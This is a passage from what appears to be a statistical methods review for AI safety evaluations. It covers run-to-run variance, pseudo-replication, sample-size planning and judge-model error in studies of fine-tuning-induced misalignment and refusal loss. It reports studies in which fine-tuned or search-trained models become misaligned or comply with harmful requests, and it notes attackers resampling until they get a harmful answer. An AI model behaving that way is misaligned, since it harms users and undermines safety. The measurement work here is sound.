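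The choice does matter for a smaller effect in the same study. Nadaf compared models trained on harmful data from one domain, such as medicine or finance, with a model trained on the same amount of harmful data spread over four. The single-domain models had an average misalignment rate of 15.4%, compared with 26.9% for the mixed-domain model. If each rate came from 670 independent answers, this gap would be more than five standard errors. When the answers are grouped into 52 clusters, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, and Nadaf reports a p-value of 0.15.

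Nadaf points out that readers of a finished paper can easily miss the error, because counting answers instead of prompts leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval. Nadaf's own study departs from its rule in one set of tests on edited models, which counted 195 rows from 75 prompts. Counting by row supported the claim that any effect was smaller than a preset bound, but counting by prompt did not, so Nadaf dropped the bound and reported only that the test had found no effect.

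Different prompts can also form clusters, such as the ten requests in a SORRY-Bench category. A model that helps with one kind of fraud may well help with another. If ρ within a category were only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 440 requests would provide about as much information as 230 unrelated ones for a claim about harmful requests in general.

No formula can correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Researchers can use the eight questions to estimate the rate on similar questions, but not on open-ended questions in general.

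### Many prompts put to one training run

Using hundreds of unrelated prompts and asking each one once avoids these problems and gives a good sample of prompts, but all the answers still come from the same two models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a corresponding error in that research, where 1,000 answers from one model are analysed as if they came from 1,000 people. A model's answers in separate conversations can be independent draws from what that model would say. But they all depend on the same weights, so they cannot show how a different model would answer.

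To see how much this matters, suppose researchers train S models under each of two conditions, and every model answers the same N prompts K times. Each answer scores 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The score is a sum of five parts:

score = μ + r + b + d + e

- μ is the average harmfulness rate for the condition, over all possible training runs and prompts.
- r is the amount by which one run's rate differs from μ by chance. Its variance is σ²_run.
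- b is the effect of the prompt that is the same under both conditions. Some requests get more compliance from any model.
- d is the effect of the prompt that is specific to one condition. A dataset might weaken refusals about fraud but not about weapons, for example. The gap between the conditions therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and ω² is the variance of that gap.
- e is the chance element in a single answer. Its variance is σ²_e.

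The researchers average the scores for each condition and subtract one average from the other. Because both conditions use the same prompts, b cancels. Each condition's average contains S independent values of r, and averaging them leaves a variance of σ²_run/S. It also contains SNK independent values of e, which leave σ²_e/(SNK). Both terms count twice, once per condition. The gap that d produces is averaged over N prompts, which adds ω²/N. The result is

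Var(difference) = 2σ²_run/S + ω²/N + 2σ²_e/(SNK).

N doesn't appear in the first term, and neither does K. Training more models reduces it, and sharing seeds across conditions may help.

The formula leaves out Chang and colleagues' finding that two runs of the same recipe can fail on different prompts. Including this would add a term that shrinks as either S or N grows. When each condition has only one run, researchers can't separate that term from ω², so ω² should be read as including it.

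The usual paired test takes the difference between the two models on each of the N prompts and estimates chance variation from the scatter of those differences. With one run per condition, the two values of r change every difference by the same amount. If luck in training made one model comply 4 points more often on every prompt, all N differences would shift by 4 points, but their scatter would stay the same. The test therefore estimates the variance as (ω² + 2σ²_e/K)/N, which omits the term for the runs.

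Confidence intervals are often calculated by resampling the prompts, but this also leaves out variation between training runs. Nadaf explains that such an interval covers a different set of prompts, but not another training run. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf therefore adds a variance term estimated from the conditions that had more than one seed. On a scale based on the log-probability of misaligned answers, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2, while the effect of spreading the data over four domains was 12.6. Ignoring run-to-run variance this small does little harm, but researchers can find out that it is small only by training more than one model.

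### How often the usual test gives a false positive

In the following invented example, two datasets have exactly the same average effect on safety. A researcher trains one model on each (S = 1) and asks both models the same 440 harmful requests once (K = 1). Let σ_run be 0.03, or 3 percentage points, which is at the upper end of the estimate from the data of Fraser and colleagues. Let ω² be 0.04, so that the gap between the conditions has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. Let σ²_e be 0.10. (The variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.25 for a prompt that the model refuses half the time and 0 for one that it always refuses, so 0.10 is an average over easy and hard cases.)

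The paired test gives a standard error of √[(0.04 + 0.20)/440], or 0.023. The true standard error also includes variation between runs, so it is √[0.0018 + 0.24/440], or 0.048, about twice as large.

In this test, a difference is significant if it exceeds 4.6 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error the test uses. But chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so about 34% of such studies will find a significant difference between two equally safe datasets, rather than the nominal 5%. For the same reason, the 95% confidence interval will contain the true difference only about 66% of the time.

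With 4,400 prompts, the test's standard error falls to 0.7 points and its threshold to 1.4. The true standard error falls only from 4.8 to 4.3 points, because most of it comes from the two training runs. About 74% of studies would then report a difference that doesn't exist. Collecting ten answers to each of 440 prompts has a similar effect, with a false positive rate of about 60%.

The false positive rate depends heavily on σ_run. The rates below assume one run per condition and one answer per prompt, with ω² and σ²_e as before.

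| Standard deviation between runs | 100 prompts | 440 prompts | 4,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 point | 6% | 9% | 36% |
| 2 points | 9% | 21% | 62% |
| 3 points | 14% | 34% | 74% |

The top of the table covers the case where fine-tuning runs barely differ. Jordan's image classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points between runs, would be very close to the first row. But with a few thousand prompts, even a standard deviation of 1 point becomes a serious problem.

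Adding more prompts improves the estimate slightly but makes the test worse. Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same harmfulness rate, so a large enough set of prompts will detect a difference, however small, and the test counts that difference as an effect of the dataset.

Hurlbert gives a similar example with beetles. A researcher divides a field in two, sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, and counts beetles in both. Before the spraying, one half happened to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50. The false positive rate is 6% with three samples from each half, 9% with ten and 16% with thirty, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples increases. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the herbicide or the control at random, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Hurlbert offers this as a way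 to tell true replication from pseudo-replication, since adding true replicates doesn't change the false positive rate when the treatment has no effect.

The same check exposes two less obvious versions of the error. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, recalls that the original paper distinguished simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudo-replication. The example with one run per dataset is the simple kind. Temporal pseudo-replication means treating repeated measurements of one unit over time as separate units, for example by counting five checkpoints from one run as five replicates.

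Sacrificial pseudo-replication occurs when a study has replicates but the test pools their data and ignores which unit each data point came from. Suppose the researcher in the invented example trains five models per dataset, averages the five answers to each of the 440 prompts, and runs the usual paired test. The false positive rate is still about 26%, even though the study contains the information needed for a correct test. The right test depends on the design, but the simplest option, which Hurlbert recommends, is to average the data within each unit and compare the averages.

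Extra prompts and answers are still useful because they measure each model more precisely. With few prompts, measurement error may be larger than the variation between runs. The best way to divide a budget between runs, prompts and answers depends on the relative sizes of the three terms in the formula.

### What the prompt-level test does establish

The paired test is valid for a claim about those two checkpoints. A company choosing between two finished models doesn't mind whether one is safer because of its dataset or its seed. The 34% in the example are false positives only for the claim that the datasets differ, and most of them correctly detect a difference between the checkpoints.

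The error is usually in the wording of the conclusion. Papers often move within a sentence from "model A complied more often than model B", which the test supports, to "fine-tuning on dataset A reduces safety", which it does not. For three of the twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, a single-run study's conclusion about insecure code would have depended on its seed.

Two runs can differ for reasons other than the data even when they share a base model, code and settings. Ecologists used to argue that similar starting conditions ruled out such differences. In the 1970s, a large research programme on marine pollution enclosed columns of seawater in plastic bags, some holding 1,700 cubic metres, and mostly used one bag per treatment. Two of its researchers reasoned that, since the bags had started out similar, later differences could not come from the water they had captured. Hurlbert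 rejected this and cited Whittaker's experience with aquariums. Tanks under supposedly identical conditions differed far more than expected, and differences that were already significant early in an experiment usually grew. Hurlbert also used the programme's own graphs to calculate the variation among four identically treated bags, and found that the standard deviation for the amount of plankton was 76% of the mean.

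Fine-tuning runs can start from identical weights, so they begin far more alike than bags of seawater. But identical starting weights don't remove the variation that arises during fine-tuning, which is what σ_run measures.

The more practical objection is that replication is expensive. Hurlbert accepted that experiments on whole lakes or rivers often can't be replicated, and that a single unit per treatment may be the best option when researchers expect a very large effect or need only a rough estimate. He objected to adding a significance test that made the result look more rigorous than it was. In a later reply to critics, he noted that valid tests exist for certain kinds of unreplicated experiment. A large effect in a single pair of runs can still be convincing. In the invented example, a difference of 20 points would be about four true standard errors. But that judgement relies on an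 outside estimate of how much runs vary, and readers should be able to see where the estimate came from.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tests whether one can predict misalignment from the training data, gives each fine-tuned model 200 multiple-choice questions and collects 20 answers to each. It counts a change as misalignment only if the change is statistically significant when analyzed by question and larger than the changes that appear when the same model is fine-tuned on harmless data. The first requirement accounts for repeated answers, since the 4,000 answers count as 200 questions. The second accounts for luck in training, which affects the harmless runs too. Comparing against harmless runs assumes that harmful data doesn't make runs more variable than harmless data does, which one can check only by repeating the harmful runs as well.

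## Planning the number of training runs, prompts and answers

A researcher with a fixed budget can spend it on more training runs, more prompts or more answers to each prompt. The variance formula shows which of these improves a comparison most, if the researcher knows roughly how large its three terms are. The invented example of two equally safe datasets used three assumed values. The standard deviation between runs was 3 percentage points (σ_run = 0.03), the variance from prompt to prompt in the gap between conditions was ω² = 0.04, and the variance from chance in a single answer was σ²_e = 0.10.

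### Dividing a budget between runs and prompts

Suppose the researcher trains five models per condition and asks each of them 440 prompts once. The variance of the difference is

0.0018/5 + 0.04/440 + 0.20/(5 × 440) = 0.00036 + 0.00009 + 0.00009 = 0.00054,

which gives a standard error of 0.023, or 2.3 points. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the training runs.

The standard error determines the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For 80% of results to exceed the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors.

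| Runs per condition | Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Total answers | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1 | 880 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 440 | 1 | 4,400 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 440 | 10 | 44,000 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 1 | 44,000 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 440 | 1 | 8,800 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

For a study with five runs per condition and 440 prompts, doubling the runs helps slightly more than using ten times as many prompts, and needs a fifth as many answers. But comparing two conditions would then take ten more training runs, so the better choice depends on prices. At the prices Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI, five more runs on each of their two datasets would cost about $277. Using ten times as many prompts would require 35,200 more answers than doubling the runs, so doubling the runs is cheaper if generating and judging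 each answer costs more than about 0.8 cents.

The multiplier of 2.8 applies when the researcher already knows the standard error. A researcher who has to estimate it from the scatter among the study's own runs needs a larger multiplier: about 3.0 with ten runs per condition, 3.2 with five and 3.8 with three. With five runs and 440 prompts, this raises the minimum detectable effect from 6.5 points to about 7.4.

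These results depend on σ_run. If it were 1 point instead of 3, the five-run design would have a standard error of 1.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce that to 0.8 points, while doubling the runs would reduce it only to 1.3, so adding prompts would be the better choice.

Survey statisticians have a rule for this trade-off. Leaving ω² aside, the most efficient number of answers to collect from each model is

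√[(cost of a run / cost of an answer) × (σ²_e / σ²_run)].

In the example, that is about 330 answers if a run costs as much as 1,000 answers, and about 1,050 if it costs as much as 10,000. The variation measured by ω² is a reason to use somewhat more prompts than this.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

A pilot study can estimate all three components if it trains several models per condition and has each model answer every prompt at least twice. The repeated answers give σ²_e. With yes-or-no labels and two answers per prompt, σ²_e is half the share of pairs that disagree, so if 20% of pairs disagree, σ²_e is 0.10. The estimate of σ²_run is the variance of the run averages within a condition minus σ²_e/(NK). The estimate of ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two conditions minus 2σ²_e/(SK).

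A few hundred prompts are enough to estimate σ²_e well, but the estimate of σ_run is much less precise because it is based on only a few runs. With five runs of one condition, the 95% interval for σ_run extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming that variation between runs is normally distributed. The number of runs a study needs grows with the square of σ_run, so if the true value is at the upper end of the interval, the study may need eight times as many runs as calculated from the pilot.

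In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varied how much of it was subtly harmful, and trained two of the versions with a second seed. One test measured how often the model declined resources or powers that its task didn't require. Compared with a model trained only on correct advice, the version trained on entirely harmful advice declined 12.1 points less often with one seed and 12.4 with the other. For the version with 75% harmful advice, the drops were 1.2 and 2.3 points.

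Despite this agreement, the standard deviation remains uncertain. Pooling the two pairs gives an estimate of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.6 points. At some values in that interval the researcher should add prompts, and at others the researcher should add runs.

Pilots can be equally unreliable for planning prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants of one question. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Qiu used pilots to predict the ratio between such standard deviations. Most predictions erred by between −11% and +16% when the pilot had 15 original questions, and by between −38% and +20% when it had six.

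Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources, and cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues showing that pilots for medical trials are usually too small for this purpose. These figures come from one model's score on an ability test, so they are only a rough guide for safety comparisons. But jailbreak prompts often share templates too, so they raise the same planning problem.

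A pilot can also use more answers than it saves. Qiu's maths pilot used 2,560 answers, while one full evaluation used 1,600, so the pilot was worthwhile only if several evaluations would reuse its estimate. Planning from earlier results requires less new sampling. On a coding benchmark, Qiu planned from the published results of three earlier systems, with a median error of 1%. A group that fine-tunes the same base model repeatedly can pool its old runs, as long as the settings are similar. A group without such data can plan for a σ_run near the top of the plausible range.

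### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of a single answer from models A and B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per prompt. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, the answers have no randomness, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.0009, or about 969 prompts, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

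If the number of prompts is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. With 198 prompts and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Collecting more than ten helps little, because the ω² term alone keeps it above 6.6 points. If more prompts of the same kind are available, 1,980 prompts with one answer each would require the same number of answers but reduce the minimum detectable effect to about 4.2 points.

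The formula has no term for variation between training runs, so it suits a comparison of two finished checkpoints but overstates the precision of a comparison between recipes. With the invented values, it implies that 753 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point difference. If each recipe is trained only once, the true standard error with 753 prompts is 4.6 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences between recipes of about 13 points or more.

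For recipes, the number of runs per condition follows from the full variance formula:

S = [2σ²_run + 2σ²_e/(NK)] / [(δ/2.8)² − ω²/N].

Detecting a 5-point difference with 440 prompts takes ten runs per condition, or about twelve with the larger multiplier for an estimated standard error. Even with unlimited prompts, it takes six. With fewer than 126 prompts, the denominator is not positive, and no number of runs would be enough to detect a 5-point difference on requests of this kind in general.

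### Rare behaviours

Rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and small changes in such rates are expensive to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The calculation uses the same formula, with p(1 − p) as the variance of each answer:

7.85 × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991)/0.005² ≈ 4,050.

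At that size, the researcher would expect about 16 misaligned answers from one model and 36 from the other.

A comparison usually requires more answers than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, because answers to related questions are correlated. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so a comparison that would require 4,000 independent answers could require up to 12,000.

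Variation between training runs makes differences harder to detect. Suppose the misalignment rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With one run per condition and 4,000 independent answers from each, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.18 to 0.33 points. With a test that accounts for variation between runs as well as between answers, the chance of detecting the half-point difference then falls from 80% to about a third.

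Kaplan's solution is to write questions to which the original model gives both aligned and misaligned answers, with neither kind rare. Sets of 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each question and two answers per paraphrase, could detect changes of roughly 3 to 11 points with a few hundred answers per model.

A model's settings can matter as much as the questions. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change of 3.2 percentage points. The version trained on 75% harmful advice differed from its control by 1.2 points, which was not significant. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points. No realistic number of additional answers with reasoning on would have revealed a difference that large.

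A sensitive set of questions can show that one condition shifts a model further than another, but the rate it produces doesn't predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. To estimate the frequency of a rare behaviour, such as how often a deployed model would help with a serious crime, the researcher still needs thousands of answers.

### How many answers to collect for each prompt

When a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, a single answer can misrepresent its behavior. *The Instability of Safety* measures how often this happens with Llama 3.1 8B, using five answers to each of 876 harmful prompts at each temperature. A single answer agreed with the majority of the five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three answers, agreement rose to 96.0% at temperature 0.7 and 94.8% at 1.0. The paper recommends one answer at temperature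 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These percentages are somewhat inflated because each small sample is drawn from the same five answers that define the majority.

That advice is for deciding how a model treats each prompt. A comparison of two conditions uses the average over hundreds of prompts, so errors on individual prompts largely cancel. Miller's rule here is to raise K until the variance from single answers is small compared with the variance between prompts.

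Training several models reduces the need for repeated answers. With five runs per condition and K = 1, each prompt already receives five answers per condition, one from each model. In the invented example, raising K to 2 reduces the standard error only from 2.33 to 2.23 points. Repeated answers are far more useful when there is one run per condition and the claim is limited to those two checkpoints. Five answers per prompt instead of one would then reduce the standard error from 2.3 to 1.3 points.

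Researchers can also use a pilot to identify borderline prompts, then collect more answers to those in the main study. In *The Instability of Safety*, requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of the instability. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Averaging the answers to each prompt before combining prompts keeps the heavily sampled ones from dominating the result.

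Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove this noise, unless temperature 0 is what the researcher wants to study. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model's probability of giving a certain answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The total variance is 1/4, with 1/12 from differences between questions and 1/6 from chance in the answers. At temperature 0, each probability rounds to 0 or 1, and differences between questions account for the full 1/4. The total variance is the same, but averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

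If an attacker can keep asking, the relevant rate may be the share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer in K attempts. In *The Instability of Safety*, among prompts that a given model ever complied with, the median expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rises with K, so both conditions need the same K, chosen in advance.

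### Making the conditions comparable

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct for differences between the conditions other than the factor under study. Kaplan's experiment shows why a harmful dataset needs a matched harmless control. The control models learned from correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions as the harmful models, with the same settings and amount of training. The unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%, a loss of 25 points. The version trained on correct advice refused 79%, so about a third of the loss may come from fine-tuning of any kind. That 8-point drop was within the noise of a 35-prompt test. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on correct advice lowered refusals by 19 points.

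Matching is rarely perfect. For a second experiment on financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so Kaplan had another model write prudent answers of similar length and tone. Differences in style between the two sets of answers could still contribute to the result.

Experiments on published methods for preserving safety often differ in many ways at once. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the experiments behind two widely cited methods, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The experiments differ in the layers trained, the adapter rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge, so a reader can't attribute a difference between their published results to the methods.

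Harmfulness doesn't change steadily as training continues, so the amount of training needs particular care. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then recovered. Comparing one method after two epochs with another after five could therefore give the opposite result from comparing them after equal training. Using the same number of steps solves this when the question is about data, such as whether harmful answers do more damage than correct ones.

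Equal numbers of training steps are less suitable for comparing mitigations. A mitigation that slows learning may look safer only because the model has learned less of its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for choosing each method's settings by task performance, as practitioners do, and then comparing safety. This design is better for advising developers, although the amount of training can differ between conditions.

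Once researchers have fixed the intended difference, they should let everything else vary from run to run. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of variation in performance on five image, language and biology tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and the order of the examples and the search for good training settings each caused about as much as the starting weights.

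Any arbitrary choice that all runs share makes their results correlated, which limits the value of extra runs just as it limits the value of repeated answers to one question. Bouthillier and colleagues show that if V is the variance of one run's result and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average never falls below ρV, however many runs the researcher adds. When only the starting weights varied, even a large number of runs was worth at most two fully independent ones, and that was on the most favourable task. Varying everything except the training settings required no extra computation and was worth up to 100 independent runs on some tasks. It took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the search for settings was repeated each time.

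For a fine-tuning study, this means drawing a new random subset of the training data and a new seed for each run, instead of reusing one subset as Fraser and colleagues did with Alpaca. The gain may be smaller than in the benchmarks, because resampling there also changed the test examples, which accounted for much of the variation. The researcher can use each new seed, and where possible each selection of training questions, once in each condition. Both conditions should also run on the same server, because Kaplan found that the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

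### When one run per condition is enough

A single training run can support the claim that an effect is possible, for example that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. One model that clearly shows the behaviour is enough, provided the original model and a matched control don't show it. But a single run can't be used to estimate how often the recipe has this effect.

Single runs can also reveal very large effects. Even if σ_run were 10 points, far more than any estimate above for refusals, chance differences between training runs would be unlikely to produce a 60-point gap.

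Yang, Padarha and colleagues argue most explicitly for using one seed in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to teach chat models to answer questions with a search engine. They then gave the models harmful requests with a short text that triggered a search before the model could refuse. The resulting searches scored up to about 70 points lower on a 100-point safety scale than those of the original chat models.

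The study covered 16 configurations (four model sizes, two training algorithms and two search setups), with one run of each. Yang and colleagues argue that the consistent results amount to replication, that the effects are too large to come from a lucky seed, and that the trend holds across checkpoints. They add that always choosing the most likely next word makes each score exact for its checkpoint.

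The first two arguments support the main finding well. Chance alone is very unlikely to push so many separately trained models far in the same direction. The argument from checkpoints is weaker, because chance in a training run affects all of its checkpoints. Even if the readings were exact, they would remove chance only from the answers, not from training, and they aren't quite exact. In *The Instability of Safety*, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of the kind Yang and colleagues trained, gave identical text in all five attempts at temperature 0 for only 18% of prompts.

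Single runs also provide little support for comparisons between configurations. Yang and colleagues report that the GRPO algorithm reduced search safety more than PPO did, and suggest that this is because of how GRPO assigns credit. But the GRPO runs also used a different learning rate and allowed four searches per question instead of two. Each configuration was run with only one seed, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

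Fraser and colleagues used a similar budget for repetition, with 20 runs on only four combinations of model and dataset. They favour this design because a single run could have reversed the apparent direction of small effects, such as that of temperature.

For a fixed number of training runs, whether to train more configurations or more runs per configuration depends on whether the claim is about the average effect or the effect in a particular configuration. Suppose a study compares fine-tuned models with their unmodified starting models, training S runs in each of C configurations. The true effect varies between configurations with a standard deviation of τ, and runs within a configuration vary with a standard deviation of σ_run. Ignoring noise from prompts and answers, the estimated average effect has a variance of τ²/C + σ²_run/(CS). Suppose τ is 5 points, σ_run is 3 points, and the study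 can train a total of 16 runs. The standard error of the average effect is 1.5 points with one run in each of 16 configurations and 2.6 points with four runs in each of four configurations. For the effect in any one configuration, the standard error is 3 points with one run and 1.5 points with four.

Training many configurations once each is therefore better for a claim about fine-tuning in general, if the configurations are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Repeating one configuration is better for recommending a particular recipe, ranking two mitigations or measuring a small effect. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, researchers who compared two methods with one run each declared a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Those rates assume that the researchers accept only improvements at least as large as a typical published one.

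Repeating a pretraining run or a long reinforcement learning run can be too expensive, but cost is a weaker reason not to repeat fine-tuning of a small model with an adapter, which may cost tens of dollars. A compromise is to run most configurations once and repeat a few to estimate σ_run. Kaplan did this in the series with different shares of harmful advice, repeating only the 75% and 100% versions. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour first changed clearly at 90% harmful advice. That result comes from a single run, but single runs at 95% and 99% showed similar or larger changes, so the 90% result is less likely to be due to a lucky seed.

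## Error added by the scoring model

The calculations so far treat every label from the judge as correct. Judges make mistakes, and some kinds distort a comparison more than others. A judge may give the same answer a different label when scoring it again. Labels may also change with the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. A judge may also make more mistakes on answers from one condition than on answers from the other. Collecting more answers averages out the random variation between repeated scorings, but not errors that come from the choice of judge or differ between conditions.

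### Scoring twice and changing the judge

Random differences between two scorings of the same answer act like randomness in the answer itself. They are part of σ²_e in the variance formula, and their effect shrinks as the number of answers grows. Kaplan found that rescoring contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise. A figure that low is worth checking, because some services store a reply and return it when they receive the same request again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated scorings at first returned stored replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

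Changing the judge model can affect a score much more than repeating the scoring with the same judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the error in an automated score between the test items, the wording of the instructions, the temperature, the judge model, repeated scoring, and interactions among these. In its safety application, three judges labelled 141 answers that four models had given to prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, their disagreement about particular answers for 16.7%, and their differing responses to the wording of the instructions for 12.4%. Repeated scoring accounted for less than 0.5%.

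Kaplan's result is compatible with this. Kaplan measured how much scores change when the same judge repeats its scoring, and Messing's figure for that is even lower. The 43.8% refers to what could change if another researcher picked a different judge.

The usual standard error reflects only the scatter among answers. In the safety application and another on political ideology, Messing found it 53% to 70% smaller than one that also accounts for the choice of judge and instructions, so the corrected intervals are two to three times as wide. Larger samples make the problem worse. Messing had three judges score pairs of chatbot answers under five wordings of the instructions, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. Intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because adding pairs narrows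 the interval around that one judge's average, which may differ from the target.

Changing only the wording of a judge's instructions can substantially change the measured harmfulness rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge twelve versions of its instructions, and the harmfulness rate for the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure. Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variance to wording by itself, but that figure is an average over three judges, so the effects of a phrase that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient largely cancel out. It also comes from a set of answers that were 94% safe, most of them unambiguously.

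### What a shared judge cancels

Researchers normally score both conditions with the same judge and instructions, which removes much of the judge's error from the comparison. If a judge adds the same amount to every model's score, the difference between conditions doesn't change.

With yes-or-no labels the cancellation is only partial. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a judge by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers it flags. If the true harmfulness rate is θ, the judge will on average report

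q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ.

When both rates are the same under conditions A and B, the reported difference is

q_A − q_B = (TPR − FPR)(θ_A − θ_B).

A judge with the same error rates in every condition can't create a difference where none exists, but it makes a real one look smaller. For example, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied misalignment caused by harmful text in the prompt, checked its judge against human labels for 320 answers. The judge's true positive rate was 85.1% and its false positive rate was 1.1%, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.4 points.

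A study's conclusions can hold under a different judge even when the size of the effect changes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaviour, rescored samples for four of its main measures with judges from other model families and reached the same conclusions about how the models compared. Schreiber and Goldstein used two judges on 100 completions from models trained on insecure and secure code. They found a gap in the same direction under both, but it was 1.04 points under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.54 under GPT-4.1-mini.

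The cancellation fails when a judge's errors depend on the condition. Anand analysed this using 350,000 scores for general answer quality. When two systems answer the same items and the same judges score them, item difficulty and each judge's overall strictness cancel. What remains is a judge's tendency to score one particular system too high or too low. Its variance falls with the number of judges but not with the number of items. Writing σ²_cj for this variance and J for the number of judges, the formula for a comparison of two conditions becomes

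Var(difference) = 2σ²_run/S + ω²/N + 2σ²_e/(SNK) + 2σ²_cj/J.

The earlier design with five runs per condition and 440 prompts had a standard error of 2.3 points. If σ_cj is 2 points, using one judge raises the standard error to 3.7 points. Averaging scores from three judges with independent biases lowers it to 2.8 points.

Anand calculated that, with one judge and unlimited items, two systems would have to score 0.40 to 1.09 points apart on a scale of 0 to 5 to differ significantly. Those figures are probably too high for a well-run study, since the nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. The problem almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. But systems shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often in this format, so researchers who use it should present every pair in both orders.

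### Fine-tuning that changes how answers read

Fine-tuning can change the length, style and fluency of a model's answers, any of which can affect a judge's labels. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) measured how much of an apparent loss of safety came from the judge. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, with three seeds. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after.

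Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. Each found an increase about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. The judge's flag rate on harmless Korean prompts was also 5.5 percentage points higher for the fine-tuned models. If the same error affected the harmful requests, the real increase there would be 7.2 points instead of 12.7.

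One author also read a random sample of answers with the condition hidden. Among the answers this reader considered safe, the judge had flagged 1 of 97 from the original model and 6 of 89 from a fine-tuned one, false-positive rates of about 1% and 7%. If the true harmfulness rate were 10% under both conditions and the TPR were equal, the measured rates would differ by 5 points. The counts are small, and human readers disagree too. This author detected no increase in harmful answers. When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the exercise on a second model family, two of four readers found an increase.

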